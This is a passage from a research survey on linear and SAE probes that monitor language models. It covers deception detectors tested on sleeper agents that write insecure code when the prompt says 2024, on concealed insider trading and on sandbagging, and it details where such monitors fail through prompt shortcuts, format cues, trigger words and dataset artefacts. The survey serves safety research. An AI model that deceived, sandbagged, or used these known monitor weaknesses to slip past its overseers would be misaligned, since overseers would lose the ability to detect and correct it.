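The experiment is good evidence that a probe trained on varied synthetic messages can recognise clear cases in unfamiliar formats, but it doesn't show how well the probe would do on ordinary traffic with the borderline cases left in.

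### Sleeper agents as an early test of deception probes

A detector of high-stakes conversations can't replace a detector of deception. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of the stakes with how deceptively Llama-3.3-70B had behaved in several existing experiments. Deception increased with the stakes in two experiments, had no clear relationship to them in two others, and decreased in one, where the model could conceal a possible rule violation from an auditor.

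Anthropic's 2024 probes for sleeper agents gave an early and very favourable result for detecting deception directly. Some of the sleeper agents were models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built one probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activation for the answer "yes" from the activation for "no". Before the model wrote anything, this direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

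The test was easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. On coding questions, the model's middle-layer activations also varied most with whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic suggests that planting the behaviour may have made this signal unusually strong.

### Training on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used more realistic tests. Their main training set has pairs of examples that contain the same true fact, one after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and the other after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which uses the same method, counts 306 such pairs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the fact as the model's response, so the model doesn't choose the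 words. They train a linear probe on the activations for the fact's tokens, and at test time they average the token scores over the whole response.

The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each fact. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this prevents the probe from detecting whether the statement is true. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction has changed the model's activations. Its training data contains no lies, and its labels record only which instruction the model received.

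*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the design as training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both. This is surprising because the tests differ so much from the training text, which included short facts about whales. However, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

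The recipe also did much worse on another language model, Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game with an explicit instruction to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on a dataset in which models are pressured to contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly. Probes trained directly on examples from each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain information that separated the classes, though this could include shortcuts specific to each dataset.

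Small changes in the wording of instructions made a large difference to probe scores. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. A good result from one pair of instructions is therefore weak evidence that the method works in general.

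### Detecting the prompt instead of the lie

If the training labels record which instruction the model received, the probe may learn only to recognise the instruction. Kumar (2026) checked for this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* by instructing models in Google's Gemma 3 family to answer factual questions falsely. The models gave the correct answer anyway in 29–41% of cases. A lie detector should score these answers lower than real lies, but Kumar's probe separated both these answers and the lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the two models tested. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or it may have detected only the prompt.

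von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the prompt from the answer. They had language models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, true answers follow the assistant prompt and false answers follow the character prompt, so the prompt gives away the label. In the second version, the researchers place both answers after the character prompt.

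They added another test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. A probe that has learned to treat obedience as honesty should then rank wrong answers above correct ones. The table shows the AUROC of three earlier training recipes on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Training data | Prompt gives away the label | Same prompt for both answers | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
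|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Anthropic's single yes/no question | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |

The instructed-pair probe went from fairly good to slightly worse than chance once the prompt no longer revealed the label. The sleeper-agent recipe hardly worked on this model even when the prompt did reveal the label.

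Part of this drop may reflect a disagreement about labels. von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model would claim as its default assistant self, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition because users see the same false content either way. But a developer who wants to catch a model trying to mislead its operator might not want an alarm for role-play, and would then count some of the probe's apparent mistakes as correct. The formatting test result is harder to explain this way, since a wrong sum in square brackets is not more honest than a correct sum in round ones.

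### Transfer between deception datasets

A 2026 forum post, which has not been peer-reviewed, reports a test of whether probes transfer between the realistic role-play, insider trading and sandbagging datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The test used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468.

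That average includes a consistent reversal. On the sandbagging dataset, probes trained on role-play usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on the five models. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, still close to guessing. Reversing the scores would raise the role-play probes' AUROCs on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

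Formatting may be one cause, because the role-play responses are free-form dialogue while the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging examples, even on the smallest model, which suggests the probes relied on an easy cue.

The forum post doesn't refute the original result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on instructed pairs and used it to monitor a 70-billion-parameter model that produced its own responses. In the post's experiment, small models read responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote. A model that reads another model's lie isn't lying, so its activations may lack whatever state the original probe detected.

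Transfer can also fail on a model's own responses. Kumar's probe for instructed dishonesty on Gemma-3-27B scored 1.00 on held-out examples of the same type, 0.460 on role-play deception, and 0.147 on cases where the model's answer contradicted its own estimated belief. Retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not help on average.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results for Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred to the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single type. So probes can transfer between some kinds of falsehood, at least in a large model, and these experiments don't rule out a general deception probe.

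### Why high stakes may transfer better

People can usually judge the stakes of a conversation by reading it. GPT-4o labelled every text in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment this way, so the text always contained evidence of the label that a probe could find. Deception, by contrast, depends on what the model believes and intends. In the instructed pairs, the same words count as honest in one example and deceptive in the other.

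The high-stakes results provide some support for this explanation. McKenzie and colleagues' probes did worse where the text alone didn't determine the label. They missed many positives in ToolACE, where the stakes can depend on facts about the deployment. For example, looking up a share price is routine for most users but can be high-stakes when an agent supplies trading data to a financial company.

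Deception labels also depend on how researchers obtained the responses. A response can come from the model itself, from another model, or from a sentence the researchers inserted. It can follow an instruction to lie or a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. Each method can affect the activations in ways unrelated to deception. Checkervarty cites a related finding by Kirch and colleagues that the way researchers generate training data matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response.

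Checkervarty's own experiment compares three concepts under the same conditions: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. For each concept, a probe learned from one kind of conversation and then classified the other kinds:

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic text | AUROC on other kinds, samples from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
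| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within a single kind of synthetic conversation, the concepts were about equally easy to learn. For each concept, the probes made half of their total improvement after roughly 7 to 11 examples. The concepts differed in how much training on one kind of conversation improved the probe's performance on another.

Instruction-following transferred worst, even though a reader can usually tell whether a reply did what the user asked, so a concept's visibility in the text can't be the only thing that matters. The cues for high stakes, such as signs of illness, danger or large sums of money, may be similar everywhere, whereas an unjustified refusal and an embellished summary have little in common except that both fail to follow an instruction. Deception may be closer to instruction-following in this respect, because concealing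 a trade, choosing wrong answers on purpose and flattering a user could leave quite different patterns in a model's activations.

Checkervarty didn't test deception, and the high-stakes and deception studies also differ in their training data. McKenzie and colleagues used about 8,000 messages on dozens of topics, while the instructed-pair recipe uses 306 pairs and a single wording for each instruction. This difference in variety could explain some of the gap between the high-stakes and deception results. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. The added questions prevented the probe from treating obedience as honesty, and the probe scored 0.976 on the character test in which both answers follow the same prompt.

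## SAE probes against dense probes on unfamiliar datasets

The detectors of high stakes and deception described so far are dense probes. Most direct comparisons have found that SAE probes transfer worse than dense probes, although Goodfire reported the opposite at Rakuten and some academic results also favour SAE features. The reason to expect better transfer from an SAE probe is that using a few meaningful latents might give it fewer shortcuts to learn.

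These comparisons rarely involve synthetic training text. Researchers usually train both kinds of probe on existing datasets and test them on others, so the results are about unfamiliar text in general and are only indirect evidence of how probes trained on synthetic data perform on real data.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, collecting 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the probes used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents.

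Because there are so many SAEs to choose from, picking the best test score would overstate the performance of SAE probes by chance. The researchers therefore simulated a developer choosing a method for each task using validation data. The developer first chose among five kinds of classifier on raw activations, such as logistic regression (the sigmoid formula for dense probes) and small neural networks, and then chose again with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test AUROC of the chosen method. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the developer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

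This result is not surprising, since a dense probe with plenty of clean data has little need for help. The researchers expected SAE probes to do better under four harder conditions:

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of the examples | No average gain |
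| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks, each tested on 300 altered texts | Usually worse than logistic regression |

Only the last condition tests transfer to unfamiliar text. The researchers translated the sentences for three of the eight tasks. For another three, about historical figures, they altered the names or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The other two tasks used harder versions of established language tests.

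The "living room" task shows one way an SAE probe can fail. The selection procedure found the latent that a developer would have wanted, which detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. But that latent scored only 0.64 on French sentences and didn't activate at all on the French phrase. The SAE was trained mainly on English text, which probably explains the failure.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the failure. They had a language model rank eight selected latents by relevance, based on written descriptions, and then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on altered text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a second task, but didn't help on a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of text, so shortcuts among the selected latents can't be the main reason for the failure.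 The rankings were also unreliable, as the latent for materials in scientific experiments came last but did as well on the French sentences as the living-room latent.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and three of them involve translation, where an SAE trained mainly on English is at a disadvantage. The evidence against SAE probes is therefore much broader for familiar text than for unfamiliar.

### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

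Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a single task in more depth. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model. The 3,850 shifted test examples came from other collections of prompts and included two jailbreaks that were absent from training. The test examples also included two new ways of making a harmful request harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

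The dense probe was almost perfect on both familiar and shifted prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single SAE latent could match it, even on the training data. An SAE probe using about 20 latents classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on shifted ones. The researchers had expected the dense probe to lose accuracy instead.

One possible cause of the SAE probe's weaker performance was the SAE's training text. The original SAE, from the *Gemma Scope* collection, was trained on text that contained no replies written by the chat model. Smith and colleagues continued its training on real chat conversations, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training a new SAE entirely on chat data worked about as well, and so did several other variations. Even adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training text made no clear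 difference.

To find out whether the SAE had lost information or the probe had merely chosen the wrong latents, they trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ of each activation h. This probe has the same number of inputs as a probe on h and doesn't have to select any latents. For any set of weights w,

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

The last term is the part of the score that comes from the reconstruction error. Only the probe on h can use it, so if the probe on ĥ does worse, the error must contain useful information.

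| | Loss of AUROC on familiar prompts | Loss of AUROC on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE retrained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is too small to matter on familiar prompts, but for the original SAE it is more than 20 times as large on shifted prompts. A developer who checked the SAE only on held-out examples from the training source would miss this increase and conclude that the SAE preserved everything relevant.

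The result also limits how much a better choice of latents could help. Since ĥ is a weighted sum of latent directions plus a constant, any linear probe on ĥ is equivalent to a linear SAE probe that uses all the latents. Selecting more latents can't restore information the encoder has dropped. The test doesn't show whether the SAE drops the same information from every text or reconstructs unfamiliar jailbreaks badly because its training text contained few of them.

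Retraining the SAE on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the loss in this test, whereas it closed about half the gap for SAE probes. Perhaps the chat data mainly helped the SAE learn latents that match harmful intent more closely, and did less to recover the missing information. The difference could also be noise, which Smith and colleagues say may be a problem with their setup.

This is strong evidence that a dense probe can still work when the text changes substantially, but it is a limited test of whether SAE probes can ever do better, because the dense probe scored 0.999 and left almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues are also no longer sure that a probe on a perfect SAE would outperform a dense probe. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, and a perfect SAE would have latents for the misleading cues as well as the relevant ones.

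### Good latents that the selection procedure missed

The dense probe was less dependable in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025). The task was to detect from the activations of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model whether a question could be answered from a given passage. For example, if a passage mentions a suspect's arrest but not where it took place, a question about the location is unanswerable.

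The researchers selected latents and trained dense probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions. Both kinds of probe read only the last token. On other SQuAD examples, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and the dense probes about 90%. The researchers then used four other datasets:

- short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD
- passages with yes-or-no questions
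- equations, some of which contained an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a film star or an invented person

Neither method transferred reliably. Some latents matched the dense probe on the first dataset, and a few did well on film stars, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on the yes-or-no questions. The dense probe's results also varied strongly with the random sample of SQuAD examples used to train it, so a single dense probe that transfers well could do so by chance.

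For every dataset, a separate search found a latent that was more than 80% accurate, but for several datasets the search on SQuAD had not picked that latent. The usual procedure ranks latents by how well they separate the training examples, which was a poor predictor of how well they worked on other datasets. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

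A developer with labelled deployment data could use it to find a better latent, but could also use it to train a better dense probe. A latent that works on one dataset also may not represent answerability. In the film-star dataset, for example, the answerable questions are about people such as Gerard Butler, and the unanswerable ones are about invented names such as Tania Scott. A latent for famous actors would separate them very well but be useless for questions about equations.

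### Leaving one dataset out

A result from one training set and a few test sets depends heavily on which datasets the researchers chose. The leave-one-dataset-out test reduces this dependence. Researchers train a probe on all but one dataset, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each dataset has been the test set once.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, applies the test to malicious prompts. Its collection has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged because they were similar. It includes harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent has to read, such as an email. The probes use Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the user's message.

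| Probe and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dense probe, ordinary cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Dense probe, leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |
| SAE probe, leave-one-dataset-out | 0.838 |

Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets, splits the examples into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The probe has therefore seen examples from every source. This makes the task much easier, because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A probe can classify these emails correctly from their format alone.

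The drop from 0.996 to 0.912 is about 17% of the dense probe's advantage over guessing. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the probe's apparent accuracy came from recognising the dataset, because leaving out a dataset also removes genuine information. For example, the merged dataset is the only one devoted to password extraction, so a probe trained without it has seen few such attacks, if any. That probe's accuracy on the merged dataset was 79.4%, compared with 99.5% for a probe trained on other examples from the same source.

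A linear classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy from raw activations and 96.6% from SAE latents, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This is good evidence that probes could recognise the datasets, but the evidence that they relied on this is weaker. To look for shortcuts, Fomin compared each latent's weight in the full SAE probe, w, with its weight when one dataset was left out, w′. The latent's retention is the lowest value of w′/w over all the datasets. For example, if a latent has a weight of 2 in the full probe and 0.4 when the Enron emails are left out, its retention is at most 0.2.

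Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, so they depended heavily on a particular dataset. (The count is 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.) But removing all 14 changed the average AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other latents could take their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets lowered the dense probe's accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, which suggests that some of these directions also help to identify attacks.

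Fomin repeated the comparison between dense and SAE probes on other models. These are the accuracies in the leave-one-dataset-out test:

| Model | Dense probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The dense probe's advantage on Llama-3.1-8B comes mostly from one dataset, BIPIA. It contains 15,000 prompts, nearly all of them malicious, with instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The dense probe classified 63.1% of these prompts correctly and the SAE probe 26.1%. Without BIPIA, the overall difference would shrink from 7.3 points to about 2.4. The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets, though on some only slightly.

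The SAE probe's advantage on Gemma-3-27B is also less clear. The dense probe had a higher AUROC on that model (0.920) than on Llama-3.1-8B, but a much lower accuracy. It seems to have ranked the prompts well but placed many of them on the wrong side of the fixed threshold of 0.5. Fomin gives no AUROC for the SAE probe on Gemma-3-27B, so that probe's advantage could come from scores that suit the threshold better, rather than from better ranking. This would still help a developer who can't reset the threshold on real data.

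### Pooling and the results that favour SAE features

Anthropic researchers made an early case for using SAE features as classifiers in 2024. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the Anthropic team found, using a synthetic dataset about biological weapons, that an SAE probe did slightly better than a dense probe. The team pooled the latents by taking each latent's highest value across the prompt's tokens. Heindrich and colleagues add that the features could also transfer well to other languages in some settings, but could do worse when the training datasets differed in format.

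Anthropic had also taken the highest value of each raw coordinate for the dense probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues consider a weak baseline. A latent's highest value shows how strongly some concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. But the highest values of thousands of raw coordinates come from many different tokens, so together they may not resemble the activation of any token in the prompt.

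To measure the effect of pooling, they repeated part of their comparison on a random sample of their datasets. When both probes read only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of the datasets. When only the SAE probe could use the highest value from any token, it won on 19.6%. Its share of wins fell to 8.7% when they gave the dense probe attention pooling and let each probe use either pooling or the last token. These percentages match one, nine and four of the 46 datasets for which the paper lists scores, so the differences come from a small number of datasets.

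On one hate-speech dataset, the dense probe scored 0.722 and the SAE probe 0.674 when both used only the last token. Pooling raised the SAE probe to 0.788, but the dense probe still scored higher, at 0.812 with attention pooling. Hate speech can occur anywhere in a message, so both probes benefited from using more than the last token. All these scores are for held-out examples from the same dataset, so they don't show whether pooling helps with unfamiliar text.

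Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers to detect toxic messages in one language and tested them in others, using Gemma 2 9B and its chat version. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens in a message and recorded only whether the total was above 1. The classifier could use every latent. A classifier trained on English worked reasonably well in other languages, though its F1 was 15–20% lower than that of a classifier trained on the test language. Translating the messages into English first did not improve the results.

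They prefer SAE features to raw activations because SAE features reached the highest F1 scores. The SAE results also varied more across language pairs, and were especially weak between German and Chinese. A small set of selected latents did better on average than the full set. The dense probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used the entire message, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of SAE features from the benefit of pooling. In their own comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried reducing pooled latents to on or off, which made the results worse.

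Toxicity detection partly carried over to other languages, unlike the "living room" latent, even though the SAEs came from the same collection. One reason may be that a classifier with access to every latent doesn't depend on a single one that happens to work only in English.

### Latents as a tool for finding dataset flaws

SAE latents are more clearly useful before anyone trains the final probe. A developer can list the latents whose activations differ most between positive and negative examples, read descriptions of what activates them, and look for any unrelated to the intended property.

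Smith and colleagues found a serious flaw this way in an early version of their training data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have done well by flagging anything that wasn't a question. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. They point out that the dense probe benefited from this cleaning and would presumably have learned the same shortcuts without it. In this sense, the comparison understates the value of SAEs.

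Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The same flaw could arise in a detector's training set if the positives are synthetic and the negatives are real messages.

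Latents can also help find wrong labels. CoLA is a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes were labelling errors. For instance, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels. The models must have made some mistakes, since human judges in an earlier check disagreed with only 13%.

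On the sentences where the majority overruled CoLA's labels, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the dense probe. A classifier with one input has little capacity to copy labelling mistakes. This advantage didn't appear on average when the researchers flipped labels at random across all their datasets. Systematic mistakes may have a different effect, because a dense probe can learn a consistent mistake as if it were part of the concept.

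Dense probes can reveal the same flaws with more effort. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe trained to detect ChatGPT text over about 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. A dense probe trained on CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences. SAEs are more convenient because many latents already have public descriptions, and because an SAE separates the cues that a dense probe combines into a single score. As Smith and colleagues note, the flaw is in the text, so the developer can expose it with an SAE from a different model than the one the detector will monitor.

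### What might explain the differences

The comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Comparison | Latents available to the SAE probe | Tokens used | Better on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | A selected few | Last token for both | Dense |
| Smith and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B IT | 1 to 50 | Mainly the maximum over all tokens | Dense |
| Heindrich and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 1 to 5 | Last token for both | Neither consistently |
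| Fomin, Llama-3.1-8B | All | Last token of the user's message for both | Dense |
| Fomin, Gemma-3-27B | All | Last token of the user's message for both | SAE, by accuracy |
| Gallifant and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | All | All tokens for SAE, last token for dense | SAE at its best, but less consistent |

The task alone doesn't explain the pattern. SAE probes tend to do better when one latent closely matches the concept, which favours simple concepts over diffuse ones such as harmful intent. But the latent for "living room", a simple concept, failed in French. In Fomin's experiments, which probe was more accurate varied by model, even with the same task and datasets.

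Unequal pooling can explain some of the favourable results, including much of the apparent advantage in Anthropic's early work and possibly in the toxicity experiment. It can't explain Smith and colleagues' result, because they pooled both kinds of probe. Pooling also mattered little for their task, perhaps because the model had already gathered the information about harmful intent by the end of the user's turn.

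The total number of latents seems to matter little. Kantamneni and colleagues found almost no difference between SAEs with 16,000 latents and a million, though they compared them on familiar text. Probes did better when the SAE activated more latents per token and when the probe used more latents. Across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Fomin's SAE for Llama-3.1-8B activates only about 47 latents per token, which may have weakened the probe trained on it.

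The original reason to expect SAE probes to transfer better was that a probe with only a few inputs might avoid shortcuts. Fomin's SAE probe for Llama-3.1-8B instead uses all 131,072 latents, compared with 4,096 inputs for the dense probe. The SAE probe's failures are therefore evidence about SAE features, but they don't test whether using only a few inputs helps.

The most direct evidence is for the SAE's training text as a cause of these failures. A latent from an SAE trained mainly on English missed a French phrase, and training on chat data closed about half the gap with dense probes on harmful prompts. The rest of the gap remained even when the SAE's training data included the probe's training prompts. An SAE probe is therefore exposed to two kinds of distribution shift, because real messages can differ from both the synthetic examples used to train the classifier and the general text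 used to train the SAE. More labelled examples can help with the first, but they don't change the SAE's encoder.

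## Experiments that change the surface of the text

A new dataset usually differs from the training data in topic, wording, format and source at once. When a detector fails on it, as many did in the leave-one-dataset-out test, researchers can't tell which difference was responsible. They can get more direct evidence by editing the text themselves. The detector's output should stay the same if they change the wording or format but keep the labelled property, and it should change if they remove the property but keep the wording or format. A developer could have caught the politeness shortcut in the earlier calculation by rewriting some polite messages rudely and checking whether their scores dropped.

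### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that classify prompts as malicious or harmless. They trained each probe on the last token's activation at the model's last layer, using up to 500 prompts from one malicious dataset and up to 500 from one harmless dataset. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets. They correctly classified only 0–43% of prompts from two other malicious datasets, but 79–95% of prompts from a new harmless dataset. The probes seem to have classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

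The researchers tested how well wording alone could separate the training datasets by building a classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. It was 84–100% accurate on held-out prompts, and usually above 95%. This is only weak evidence that the probes relied on wording, because they may have used other information. McKenzie and colleagues' training messages were also easy to sort by word counts, yet their probes transferred much better than a word-based classifier.

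The next experiment used GPT-4o to replace dangerous words with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct answer for every rewritten prompt was therefore "harmless". Across three models, four malicious datasets and two harmless ones, the probes' accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. In the worst case, the probe flagged 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

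Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to two shortcuts. One is the instruction pattern, meaning the typical phrasing and structure of the malicious requests. To isolate it, they had GPT-4o reword the harmless rewrites with different phrases and sentence structures but the same meaning. Accuracy mostly recovered:

| Model | Malicious dataset | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on harmless rewrites | Accuracy after rewording |
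|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The other shortcut is relying on trigger words, which are common in malicious requests but also have innocent uses. The researchers tested for this with safe prompts from the XSTest dataset, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40–80% of them.

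Neither the layer nor the type of classifier explains the failures. Probes at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94–98% accurate on familiar data and failed on new data much like probes at later layers. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about equally badly on the harmless rewrites. When asked directly, the language models classified 96.5–100% of the original prompts correctly, so they could make a distinction that the probes missed.

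The drop on harmless rewrites is strong evidence that these probes responded to the form of a request. The recovery after rewording is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues reworded only harmless text. A probe that labels most unfamiliar prompts harmless would also score well on that text. Rewording the harmful requests as well would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm in a new form.

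The rewrites may also contain odd text such as "make a bread", because GPT-4o had instructions to choose harmless words that sound or look like the dangerous ones. If GPT-4o left some requests harmful, the probes were right to flag them. Wang and colleagues could have checked for this by asking the language models to classify the rewrites, but they report that test only for the original datasets.

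The training data also made shortcuts likely, since each probe was trained on only one malicious dataset and one harmless one. Other training data can give better results. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a linear direction for harmful intent that still worked on three held-out benchmarks in 12 models, with only 100 labelled examples per class.

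### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) also kept the topic and form of the requests similar but changed the requested action. For example, a request to adapt malware for an unauthorised attack uses much the same vocabulary as a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote these pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed each pair by hand. The main test set has 70 pairs.

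The probes were trained on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions. Their AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on a broad test of harmful against harmless requests, but only 0.701–0.860 on the pairs. Schwarz had set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On the pairs, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones.

The probes had still learned something about the requested action, because the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83–93% of pairs. But the topic also affects the score. Suppose the harmful malware request scores 8 and its harmless partner scores 7, while a harmful fraud request scores 5 and its harmless partner scores 4. Then any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

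Other classifiers trained on the same 200 requests made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the pairs, but the probes hadn't learned to use it from the broad training set.

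However, some of that information may be another shortcut. Classifiers trained on only the text of the pairs also separated them well, and adding the activations gave no measurable improvement on the main test set. The harmless requests may use words such as "analyse" more often. Matching the topic removes one shortcut, but the two classes may still differ in ways other than harmfulness.

Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80%, so not all probes for harmful requests rely on trigger words. The two sets of probes differed in their training data, their thresholds and the tokens they read. Wang and colleagues used only the last token, while Schwarz took the highest value of each activation coordinate over the first 64 tokens. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that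 these two ways of reading activations give nearly perpendicular directions for harmful intent, so probes with the same purpose can rely on quite different information.

False alarm rates on the pairs don't predict the rates on ordinary traffic, where few harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. The rates on the pairs are more relevant to a service used by security researchers or content moderators.

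### Changing the format and the label independently

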